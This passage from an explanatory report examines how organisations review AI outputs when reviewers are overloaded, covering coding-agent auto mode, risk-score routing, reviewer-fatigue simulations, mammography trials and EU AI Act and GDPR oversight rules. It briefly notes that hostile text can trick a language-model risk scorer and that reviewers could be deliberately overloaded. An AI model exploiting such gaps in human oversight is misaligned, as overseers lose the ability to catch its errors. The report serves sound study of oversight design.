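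Reviewers spend far fewer hours if they save this care for the work that could do the most damage. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes some customers who already work this way. A cloud engineer at the software company Gusto switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each of the agent's actions himself. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out.

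Anthropic chose these customers for an article promoting auto mode, so they may be more careful than most. Users also have to notice that a task has become risky before they switch to manual approval, and a long session can start in a practice folder and end in a live system. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve emails or messages to other people, so the restriction applies even if he forgets to change modes.

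## Sending fewer cases to human reviewers

An engineer who switches back to manual approval before risky work is sorting cases by hand, and has to remember to do it. An organisation can automate the sorting by giving each case a risk score, approving low-scoring cases automatically and sending the rest to people. Auto mode differs in that software also decides most of the doubtful cases.

### Scores and thresholds

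A risk score can come from fixed rules, a model trained on past cases or a language model that reads the case. AWS recommends combining what an organisation knows in advance about an operation, such as its type and what it would affect, with signals from the request itself, such as the time of day and any recent anomalies. It says fixed rules should determine the final rating, because hostile text in a request could cause a language model to mark it as low-risk. As a starting point, it suggests letting an agent read data freely, requiring one reviewer for minor changes, and setting stricter requirements for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

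Any threshold for sending cases to a reviewer produces two kinds of error: missed errors, which are wrong cases that score below the threshold and pass unexamined, and false alarms, which are sound cases that score above it and take up a reviewer's time. Lowering the threshold reduces missed errors but increases false alarms, so the best setting depends on how much harm each kind does.

If the score is a probability, the calculation is short. Let p be the probability that a case is wrong, d the reviewer's detection rate, K the cost of an error that gets through and r the cost of a review. A review is worthwhile if p × d × K is greater than r, so the threshold is

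p = r/(d × K).

Suppose a review takes 4 minutes, a wrong case that gets through takes 3 hours (180 minutes) to put right, and reviewers catch 80% of wrong cases. The threshold is then 4 ÷ (0.8 × 180), or 2.8%. If an error took 30 hours to put right, the threshold would fall to 0.28%. If tired reviewers instead caught only 40% of wrong cases, it would rise to 5.6%, because each review would save less time on average. The formula ignores sound cases that reviewers wrongly reject. The organisation makes this trade-off openly and in advance, whereas Bartolucci and Vivo's reviewer makes a similar one at a glance.

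The example office receives 900 cases a day and can review 720. Suppose its scores divide the cases like this:

| Risk | Cases a day | Share wrong | Wrong cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 1% | 3 |
| Medium | 400 | 4% | 16 |
| High | 200 | 20% | 40 |

With a threshold of 2.8%, the office reviews the 600 medium-risk and high-risk cases. Utilisation is 83%, so waits are short. Reviewers catch 80% of the 56 wrong cases they receive, and about 14 wrong cases a day get through in total, including those nobody reviewed. If the office instead chose the 300 unreviewed cases at random, about 28 wrong cases a day would get through. It could also review all 900 cases by spending 3.2 minutes on each, but this would let fewer wrong cases through than routing by risk only if reviewers still caught more than 76% of errors at that speed.

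Routing might also make reviewers more accurate, because people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are more common. In this example, routing raises the share of wrong cases among those reviewers see from 6.6% to 9.3%.

### Deciding who reviews what

Sometimes more cases exceed the threshold than reviewers can handle. If the office had 600 medium-risk cases instead of 400, 800 cases a day would qualify for review. The office would have to raise the threshold until reviewers could handle the remaining cases, preferably with capacity to spare. But skipping each medium-risk case would save 4 minutes of review and add an average of 5.8 minutes of later repairs, so hiring another reviewer would probably be worthwhile.

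The office also has to decide which reviewer gets which case, a problem researchers call "learning to defer". The simplest systems pass a case to a person whenever the software's confidence is low, even if the person is likely to be just as unsure. More advanced systems also estimate how likely the person is to be right.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) adds a limit on how many cases each person can take. Its method minimises the total cost of wrong decisions within those limits. One model estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent. A second, trained on past decisions, estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A solver then searches for the best overall assignment for a whole batch, such as a day's cases. If it assigned cases one at a time, the best analyst might reach their limit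 before getting the case where their judgement would help most.

The test used a public dataset of one million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, modelled on real ones. Software flagged suspicious applications, which were then divided among a classifier and nine simulated analysts. In the main setting, accepting a fraudulent application counted as about 17.5 times as bad as rejecting an honest one. At that ratio, a bank should reject an application once the probability of fraud exceeds about 5.4%, rather than 50%.

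In one test at that ratio, rejecting every flagged application led to losses equivalent to 4.79 missed frauds per 100 applications. The figure was 4.58 when the classifier decided them all, 4.0 when they were shared out at random, 3.63 with an earlier deferral method, and 3.4 with the new method. Alves and colleagues report an average reduction of 8.4% in losses from mistakes across six scenarios with different costs and volumes. Their method was significantly better than the earlier one in five scenarios, but no better than random assignment in the sixth.

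The gain is worthwhile, but the simulated analysts never got tired, and the classifier received only about a tenth of the flagged applications. The test therefore shows the benefit of matching cases to people, but not how far an organisation can safely cut the number of cases people see.

With matching, the best analyst may get the hardest cases and then look worse than colleagues in performance reviews. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide new data for retraining the system.

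### Allowing for fatigue

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that people stay equally accurate as they work. Its system, FALCON, decides whether the AI or a person should classify each image in a series. It aims for the highest accuracy over the whole session while keeping the person's share of the work within a set range, such as 55% to 65%. Each image the person classifies tires them a little, so FALCON has to weigh the benefit of asking them now against the risk of making their later answers less accurate.

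The simulated person improves briefly while warming up. After the peak, accuracy falls along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = floor + (peak − floor)/(1 + e^(k(n − m))).

Here n is the number of images the person has classified, m is the number at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its peak to its floor, and k is how steep the decline is. With a peak of 100% and a floor of 70%, accuracy is 85% when n equals m.

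Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four image collections: everyday objects, colon tissue, microscope images from mouse bone, and photographs that convey emotions. Averaged over all possible divisions of work between the AI and the person, FALCON's accuracy was 0.9 to 3 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. In further tests with the everyday objects, each method had trained on the fatigue pattern it would face. FALCON's lead was then 5 points when people tired quickly and 0.8 points when they hardly tired.

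FALCON's strong result is unsurprising, since its simulated people tired in the way it had been trained to handle. Zhang and colleagues also tested it with a fatigue curve from an older study of radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. FALCON still came first, but the images were of colon tissue and no radiologist took part. The model treats every image as equally tiring and allows no recovery during a session, so it can't show the value of a break. It also can't save a difficult image for a fresh reviewer the next morning.

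*Oversight Has a Capacity*, by the independent researcher Emre Turan, uses a simpler simulation to find the point at which sending more cases to a reviewer does harm. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Many were deliberately ambiguous or disguised. Fixed rules scored the clear cases from 0 to 100, and a language model scored the others. Actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer with this probability of making the right decision:

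reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

Here n is the number of reviews so far, and C is how many the reviewer can do before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review until the 65th, and then stays at 20%.

A dangerous action can get through because it scores below the threshold for human review or because a tired reviewer approves it. Turan varied the threshold to find what share of actions to send to reviewers so that the fewest dangerous ones got through.

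| Reviews before tiring | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer has a capacity of 25 reviews, sending 80 of the 125 actions for review lets through about 35 of the 83 dangerous ones. Sending all 125 lets through about 47, because the reviewer spends almost half the session at 20% reliability.

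Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in real reviewers, and says that the result follows directly from it. The result depends on reliability falling, not just on it being low. A reviewer who caught 17% of dangerous actions throughout should still see every action, since a small chance of stopping a dangerous one is better than none. Real reviewers also make mistakes when they are fresh, as the testers in Anthropic's study did. The high percentages in the table partly reflect how hard the actions were to score. To let no dangerous action pass, the threshold had to be so low that nearly all the safe actions also went to review.

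No human reviewers took part, and Turan alone decided which actions counted as dangerous. To measure how much reviewers might disagree, Turan had a language model play a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer and label the actions in each role. Agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The model labeled 87 actions safe in the pragmatic role and 45 in the cautious role, so a different person's labels might have changed the results considerably.

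An organisation therefore shouldn't adopt 64% as a target. It could estimate its own fatigue curve by placing seeded cases at random points in reviewers' shifts, and use that curve to set the threshold. Someone could also overload reviewers on purpose, which is another reason to limit the number of cases sent to them.

### Sampling the cases that pass

However good the threshold is, nobody has examined the cases below it, so someone still needs to check a random sample of them. If the true error rate is p, the probability that n sampled cases contain no errors is

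(1 − p)^n.

If the error rate is 1%, a sample of 300 cases has about a 5% chance of containing no errors. So if the organisation samples 300 cases and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases sampled.

Rare errors require much larger samples. For an error that affects one case in 1,000, a sample must include about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of containing even one example. If the example office checks 10 of the 300 cases it passes each day, it will check 300 cases in 30 working days, but 3,000 will take 300 working days, which is more than a year. By then the office will have passed 90,000 cases, about 90 of them with the error.

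Sampling detects common failures much faster. If an update to the AI system made 5% of the passed cases wrong, the same 10 checks a day would have a 92% chance of finding at least one within five working days. An organisation could also increase the sample for a few weeks after each update, when new kinds of error are most likely.

These calculations assume that whoever checks the sample notices every error, which is optimistic when errors are this rare. If the checker notices only half, 300 apparently clean cases show only that the error rate is below about 2%. The checker should therefore have more time per case than an ordinary reviewer, and seeded cases can show how many errors the checker misses.

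The sample also needs to include cases with very low scores. Checking only cases just below the threshold would help decide whether to move it, but would miss serious errors that the system scores as completely safe.

### Routing in breast cancer screening

Breast screening is a much stronger test of routing than the simulations, because the patients are real and many missed cancers are eventually discovered. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial, reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI.

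In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each that scored 10 (7.2% of the total), so none went unread. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or higher, and radiologists were instructed to look at the marks only at the end of their own reading.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
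| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The last row shows interval cancers, which are found after a woman's normal screening result and before her next screening, or within two years. Some grow quickly and may not have been visible at the screening, but the radiologists missed others.

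The trial's main purpose was to show that AI-supported screening did not lead to many more interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a reduction of 12%. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. This range rules out the researchers' limit of a 20% increase, but it does not show that AI reduced interval cancers. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the count but stronger than the statistics justify. There is better evidence that screening with AI found a larger share of all the cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8% without it.

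Routing accounts for most of the time saved, but it may not account for the extra cancers detected. The marks on the mammograms may have helped radiologists find those, and the trial cannot separate the two effects. It does show that routing and marks together nearly halved the number of readings with no measurable loss in detection. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

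Radiologists could also see the score while they read. Hernström and colleagues intended this to help them raise fewer false alarms on low-risk mammograms and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. But a low score could also make a radiologist too relaxed, and low-risk mammograms had only one reader. Radiologists did not simply defer to high scores. They were told to call back women in the software's top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 38.9% of them.

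The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one make of mammography machine and 16 mostly experienced radiologists. Many Swedish regions have begun to use the method, according to Lund University. An organisation that reviews the work of AI agents should be more cautious about copying the method, because the organisation may never learn about the errors it missed, and a new version of the agent may make different errors.

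A Spanish trial tested letting low-risk mammograms pass with no human reading. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that Elías-Cabot and colleagues applied the standard and AI methods in parallel to 31,301 women. Under the AI method, software classified 19,917 mammograms as normal, and two radiologists read each of the other 11,384 with AI support. This reduced the number of readings from 62,602 to 22,768, or by 64%, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast Cancer Screening*. The AI method found about 15% more cancers but also called back about 15% more women, so it did not meet the trial's requirement that callbacks stay at a similar level.

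### Errors nobody foresaw

The main objection to routing is that a risk score reflects errors people already know about, because they wrote rules for them or because the errors appear in past data. If Nevada's tool overlooked a document, for example, its draft ruling could still be well written and cite the right laws, so a risk score based only on the draft's text would probably be low. If low-scoring rulings took effect without a referee's review, the claimant would be the first person who could notice the omission.

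*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, a retrospective study, compared the scores that two versions of an AI system gave to known cancers. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, which appeared later, the figures were 44.5% for the newer version and 45.0% for the older. The update therefore improved the system's scores only for cancers that radiologists were already finding. Still, the system gave its highest score to nearly half of the interval cancers, so it does not simply miss the same cancers as the radiologists.

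Random sampling can partly fix this weakness because it doesn't depend on the score. If someone checks a few of Nevada's low-scoring rulings against the full files, they will eventually find the missing documents, and the agency can add a rule for them. Sampling also helps with retraining. If a model is retrained only on reviewed cases, its training data leaves out the errors it wrongly scored as safe, and it may keep missing them.

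But sampling cannot prevent the errors it finds if the cases have already taken effect, and it helps little with a single disaster. The example office checks one passed case in thirty, so a command that deletes a customer's database has a 29 in 30 chance of escaping the sample, and checking it afterwards would not restore the data. The checker may also not recognise a new kind of error, particularly if spotting it requires information outside the file.

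It is safer to require review of any case that could do serious or irreversible damage, whatever its score. AWS's stricter treatment of payments and deletions is an example. A rule based on potential damage doesn't require anyone to predict how an action will go wrong, although someone still has to recognise which actions are dangerous.

Such rules use up review capacity. If 100 of the office's 300 low-risk cases involved payments, sending them all to review would raise the daily load from 600 to 700 cases, utilisation to 97%, and the average wait from 2.5 minutes to 17.5. To make room, the office could raise the threshold for cases whose errors are easy to reverse, and check a larger sample of those.

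## What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it. Under Article 26, the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, must staff that oversight. Neither article mentions backlogs, so how they apply to an office with more cases than it can review is partly a matter of interpretation.

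### Which systems count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. AI that is a safety component of a product covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or is itself such a product, is high-risk if the product needs an independent safety assessment. Software that scores mammograms would usually qualify. Annex III lists particular uses in eight areas, including education, employment, credit, public benefits, policing and the courts.

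A European version of Nevada's appeals tool would very probably be high-risk, because Annex III covers systems that help decide who receives essential public benefits. An ordinary coding agent would not be high-risk, so Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to most developers' permission prompts. A system like Cigna's might also fall outside the rules, since Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in health insurance but does not mention claims handling.

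A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category just by adding a reviewer. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. A provider can claim an exemption if the system performs only a minor task, such as preparing material for a later assessment, and does not profile people. Human involvement may help show that the task is minor. But a system that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than prepare material, so a tool that drafts rulings could not use that exemption.

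The guidelines also affect routing by risk score. Software that sorts applications by type can count as performing a narrow procedural task, but software that scores or ranks them generally cannot. The European Commission would treat connected components as one system if together they materially influence a decision. Software that chooses which benefit claims a person will examine would therefore probably be high-risk too, and someone would have to oversee it.

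The European Commission published the draft guidelines for consultation in May 2026. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They deal only with classification, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on what providers and deployers of high-risk systems must do.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The article has five paragraphs, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces with all amendments up to July 27, 2026.

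Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that natural persons, meaning human beings, can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. An automated checker can therefore assist the overseers but cannot replace them. Overseeing a system in use is different from approving each of its outputs.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when the system is used as intended and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. Any provider can foresee that some customers will buy a fast system and keep the same number of reviewers. This may not count as misuse, because the Act defines misuse as use outside the intended purpose. But the intended purpose includes the conditions of use that the provider specifies, so a customer who exceeded a maximum load for each reviewer set in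 the instructions would be outside the intended purpose, or nearly so.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate" with the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a provider could deal with overload by building an approval gate that slows the system when the backlog gets too long. It could also leave the pace to the deployer and specify how much time a reviewer needs for each case.

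Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do.

| | Overseers must be able to | Example with a draft benefit ruling |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults | Know that the tool sometimes overlooks documents |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a well-written draft can be wrong |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Distinguish a fact in the file from the tool's inference |
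| (d) | Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all | Write the ruling without the draft |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt all drafting after a faulty update |

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider does not have to enable all five to the same degree in every system.

The provision on automation bias is the weakest of the five, since people can know about the bias and still defer to the machine. The duty to let overseers understand and monitor the system could achieve more. In the heart-sound trial by Schlicker and colleagues, participants relied on an out-of-date accuracy figure. A provider that gave a hospital such a figure and no way to check it would struggle to show that physicians could detect "unexpected performance".

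Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

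Article 14 contains no other requirement that people confirm individual outputs before anyone acts on them. Lawmakers included this rule once but not for benefits, credit or recruitment, which suggests that approval of every output is not a general requirement. Effective oversight of some systems may still be impossible without it, so the question remains open for any particular system.

### Who has to supply the reviewers

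The staffing duty is in Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, paragraph 2 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Paragraph 3 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and activities when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

Neither article sets a ratio of reviewers to cases, a minimum review time or a general duty to approve every output. A regulator acting against an overloaded office would have to rely on broader words, the most useful of which is probably "support". A referee who knows the law, has trained on the tool and has the authority to reject any draft, but has only forty seconds to read each one, arguably lacks the necessary support.

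Interpreting "support" to include time for review fits the purpose of oversight better than a narrower reading, because a reviewer who cannot examine a case is unlikely to prevent any harm in it. But this is only an interpretation, and a deployer could reply that support means software, advice and backing from managers, and that legislators would have mentioned time if they had meant to include it. The deployer's freedom to organise its own resources also counts somewhat against the broader reading.

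The provider's instructions could make a specific workload limit binding, because Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow them. The freedom in paragraph 3 does not remove that duty. If the instructions required ten minutes for each case, an office that allowed four minutes would probably be in breach. But providers may be reluctant to include such a limit, since it would make the system look slower and more expensive to potential customers.

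Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. So if seeded cases showed that an overloaded office's reviewers were missing most of the wrong decisions, the office might have to stop using the system until it fixed the problem. Deployers must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If the logs record when each case was opened and approved, an inspector could use them to estimate how long reviewers spent on each case.

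### Dates and penalties

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for Annex I systems, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for Annex III and August 2, 2028 for Annex I. The reasons given in the preamble are late standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities.

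The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 or 26. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* likewise describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged. The Omnibus rewrote the separate duty to promote AI literacy among staff, clarifying that organisations need not guarantee any specific level of literacy. People who oversee high-risk systems must still have the "necessary" competence.

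Many older systems will be exempt from the rules for some time. The Act applies to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The preamble extends this exemption to further units of the same type and model. An employer could therefore buy an older recruitment tool in 2028 and have no duty under Article 26 to staff its oversight. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change, so a benefits agency with an older system may have more than two extra years. Frequent updates could end the exemption sooner, depending on which changes count as significant.

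Article 14 may also apply only in part to some products. The Omnibus allows limits on certain requirements for Annex I systems, including human oversight, where another safety law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify these limits. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a separate regime, under which the Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the machinery rules.

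Providers that breach their obligations, including compliance with Article 14, face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties*. Deployers that breach their duties face the same maximum fines, according to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and the European Union has extended this rule to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies. Each country decides how far it will fine its own public authorities.

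The planned guidelines may matter more than their non-binding status suggests. The Omnibus requires member states to take the Commission's guidelines into account when setting rules on penalties, and it added Article 26 to the provisions the guidelines must cover. If the Commission wrote that "support" includes enough time for each case, a deployer would find it much harder to argue otherwise.

### Whether automatic approval can comply

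No court has yet ruled on whether automatic approval can satisfy Article 14, but a deployer could make a reasonable case that it can. The article requires people to be able to oversee the system, not to approve everything it produces. The power to "reverse" an output makes sense only if some outputs have already taken effect. Recital 73, in the Act's preamble, refers to people deciding "if, when and how to intervene", which describes someone who monitors the system at least as well as someone who approves each output. If oversight measures have to be commensurate with the risks, a deployer should be able to spend less review time on cases where an error would do little harm.

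Paragraph 4 also provides the best argument against automatic approval. Overseers must be able to override the output "in any particular situation", and they cannot override a decision they do not know about. If the example office lets 180 of its 900 daily cases through unseen, reviewers have a realistic chance to override only the other 720, even though the override button may work for all 900.

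The deployer could answer that paragraph 4 requires only that reviewers be able to oversee the system, and that a reviewer could open any of the 180 cases. This answer is convincing only if reviewers have time to open some of them and a way of knowing which ones need attention, and an overloaded office may have neither.

Whether automatic approval complies will therefore probably depend on how the office chooses the cases and whether it can undo mistakes. Choosing cases by risk is most likely to comply. If an office automatically passed small, low-risk adjustments to a benefit, examined a random sample of them and corrected mistakes quickly, its oversight would still be related to the risk. Automatic refusals of emergency housing support would be much harder to justify, because a family could lose its home before anyone reversed the decision.

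Automatically approving cases when a time limit expires is difficult to defend even for moderate risks, because how long a case has waited has nothing to do with how much harm an error would do. Blocking expired cases would at least keep people in control of what takes effect.

A provider may meet every requirement of Article 14, with clear explanations and a working override, while the deployer gives reviewers too little time to use them. Review is then only nominal, and any breach would probably be the deployer's, under Article 26. An office with a human signature on every case could therefore be further from compliance than one that openly approves its safest cases without review and examines the rest properly.

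### Spain's advice on high volume

Spain's AI supervisory agency takes a stricter view in its guide to Article 14, revised in December 2025 (AESIA, 2025). The agency considers that a person usually needs to validate each action in high-risk uses, "even if the volume of actions is high". It does not particularly recommend on-the-loop oversight for these uses, because harm to people's fundamental rights may be hard to reverse.

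One of AESIA's hypothetical examples is a system that proposes how much aid a family should receive. An official reviews the applications one by one and validates each amount against the family's economic and social information. AESIA says approval is required here because the decision seriously affects the family and the process doesn't require an immediate answer. In its other example, a doctor validates or adjusts each dose that the system proposes for a patient's insulin pump.

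If the example office handled aid applications and followed this advice, it could not pass its 300 low-risk cases automatically. It would have to review all 900 cases a day, but it has capacity for only 720. The guide offers no solution, although it acknowledges in the same passage that human intervention in every action is often impossible at high volume. Elsewhere it is more flexible, saying that intervention in every decision cycle is "in many cases" neither possible nor desirable, and recommending more demanding checks and governance where people can exercise less oversight.

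The guide is not legally binding. AESIA wrote it as part of a Spanish pilot scheme, before the Omnibus, and planned to update it afterwards. It also leaves the choice of oversight level to the deployer. Even so, a Spanish deployer that plans to approve high-risk cases automatically would be wise to put in writing why it is departing from its national agency's advice.

AESIA also recommends that the system record both the action it proposed and the one the person finally took. This record would show how often reviewers changed the outcome, but not whether they were right to do so. The guide suggests testing reviewers with deliberate errors to check their judgment.

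### The draft standard

A European standard may eventually give providers more precise instructions. Under the Act, a high-risk system is presumed to meet the relevant requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard, which is one that European standards bodies wrote at the Commission's request and the EU has listed in its Official Journal. Providers can comply another way, but they would then have to show that their approach meets the requirements.

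The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published an English version on August 7, 2026 and took comments until October 7 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). BSI, the British standards body, describes it on the page *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* as a document for any sector, intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in late October 2026, lists only a quality-management standard as published and the rest as still in development.

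DIN makes the contents list of prEN 18229-3 public and sells the draft. The headings "Reaction timeframe", "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" and "Overload and conflict" bear directly on reviewer overload, but they don't show what the clauses require. The clause on overload must be short, since four other headings begin on the same page (page 15). That leaves hardly any room for a detailed method of calculating how many cases a reviewer can handle.

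The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. None of these names suggests that a person must approve every output in advance, but the part on remote biometric identification includes a clause on using technical means to prevent unreviewed identification outputs. This is consistent with the view that Article 14 requires prior approval only for biometric identification, although the clauses themselves may restrict the use of retrospective review.

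Other headings cover testing for automation bias, the review of oversight assignments, and measures for deployers to carry out. Deployers would probably find any workload limit among those measures, in the provider's instructions. The text and headings could still change before publication.

### When a signature does not count

The AI Act does not affect European data-protection law, which restricts automatic decisions whether or not the Act classifies the system as high-risk. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the organisation must have safeguards. Where it relies on a contract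 or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a human signs it. In their guidelines on automated decision-making, revised in 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities said that human involvement must be meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the system's result without actually influencing it, the decision is still solely automated. This is very close to the definition of nominal review.

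The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber in 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber argued that a specialist team had made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court rejected the argument because Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was more than symbolic. In a simpler parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, Amsterdam judges treated deductions made from drivers' pay without any human involvement as solely automated decisions.

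Later that year, the Court of Justice considered a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had produced a score for someone whose loan application was then refused. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, both organisations might avoid having to explain the result, since the lender would not know how the score arose and the agency could deny having decided anything.

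The SCHUFA ruling could also affect an office whose reviewers almost always accept the AI system's proposal. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal, so a high acceptance rate is relevant evidence. But it isn't conclusive, because a careful reviewer with an accurate tool would also approve nearly every proposal. The Court of Justice did not say how strongly a person may rely on a score before the score counts as the decision.

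An organisation's best defence is evidence of what its reviewers did, such as which documents they opened, how long they spent and which proposals they changed. Cigna's reported average of 1.2 seconds per refusal would be very hard to defend. Breaches of Article 22 of the GDPR can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, more than the AI Act's maximum for poor oversight.

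Article 22 also complicates routing by risk. If a benefits office approves low-risk claims without a human decision, each approval is a solely automated decision, even if the risk score is accurate and the sampling is careful. The office then needs one of the exceptions, most likely a law that authorises the practice. Even if the AI Act permits an office to oversee some cases only after the fact, the GDPR may require a human decision on each of them. Disputes are more likely to concern refusals, because applicants have little reason to contest a decision in their favour.

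The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, warned in a September 2025 paper on human oversight of automated decisions that many common assumptions about oversight are too optimistic. It also warned that a person's presence can create false confidence in a system if they have no real influence on the outcome.

### Whether oversight rules do harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He also found that relying on this oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials can answer criticism of a system by pointing to the person who has the final word. When the system fails, that person may also take the blame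 for a mistake they had little chance of catching.

Cigna's defence in California shows how this can work outside government. Its plans promised that a medical director would make the decision, which was meant to protect patients, but in court Cigna used its doctors' signatures to argue that it had kept the promise.

One reply to Green's objection is that the AI Act requires more than oversight. Providers must also manage risks, use suitable data and meet requirements for accuracy and robustness. Under Article 14(2), oversight is particularly for the risks that remain. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category, so a provider cannot use one to avoid these duties. This answers part of the objection, but a system can meet all these requirements and still produce more decisions than anyone can check.

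Others accept that individual overseers are unreliable and want to design institutions that account for this. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Laux (2023) proposes principles such as limited terms for overseers, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. These could reduce overseers' mistakes and make the rest easier to find, but they would also take up more staff time, which an overloaded office lacks.

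Green's evidence could also be read as a case for improving oversight rather than relying on it less. Radiologists in the Swedish screening trial worked well with AI support, and they had a well-tested system, a manageable workload and a clear task. Green could fairly answer that the trial supports his own proposal, because it provided evidence from real use before many Swedish regions adopted the method.

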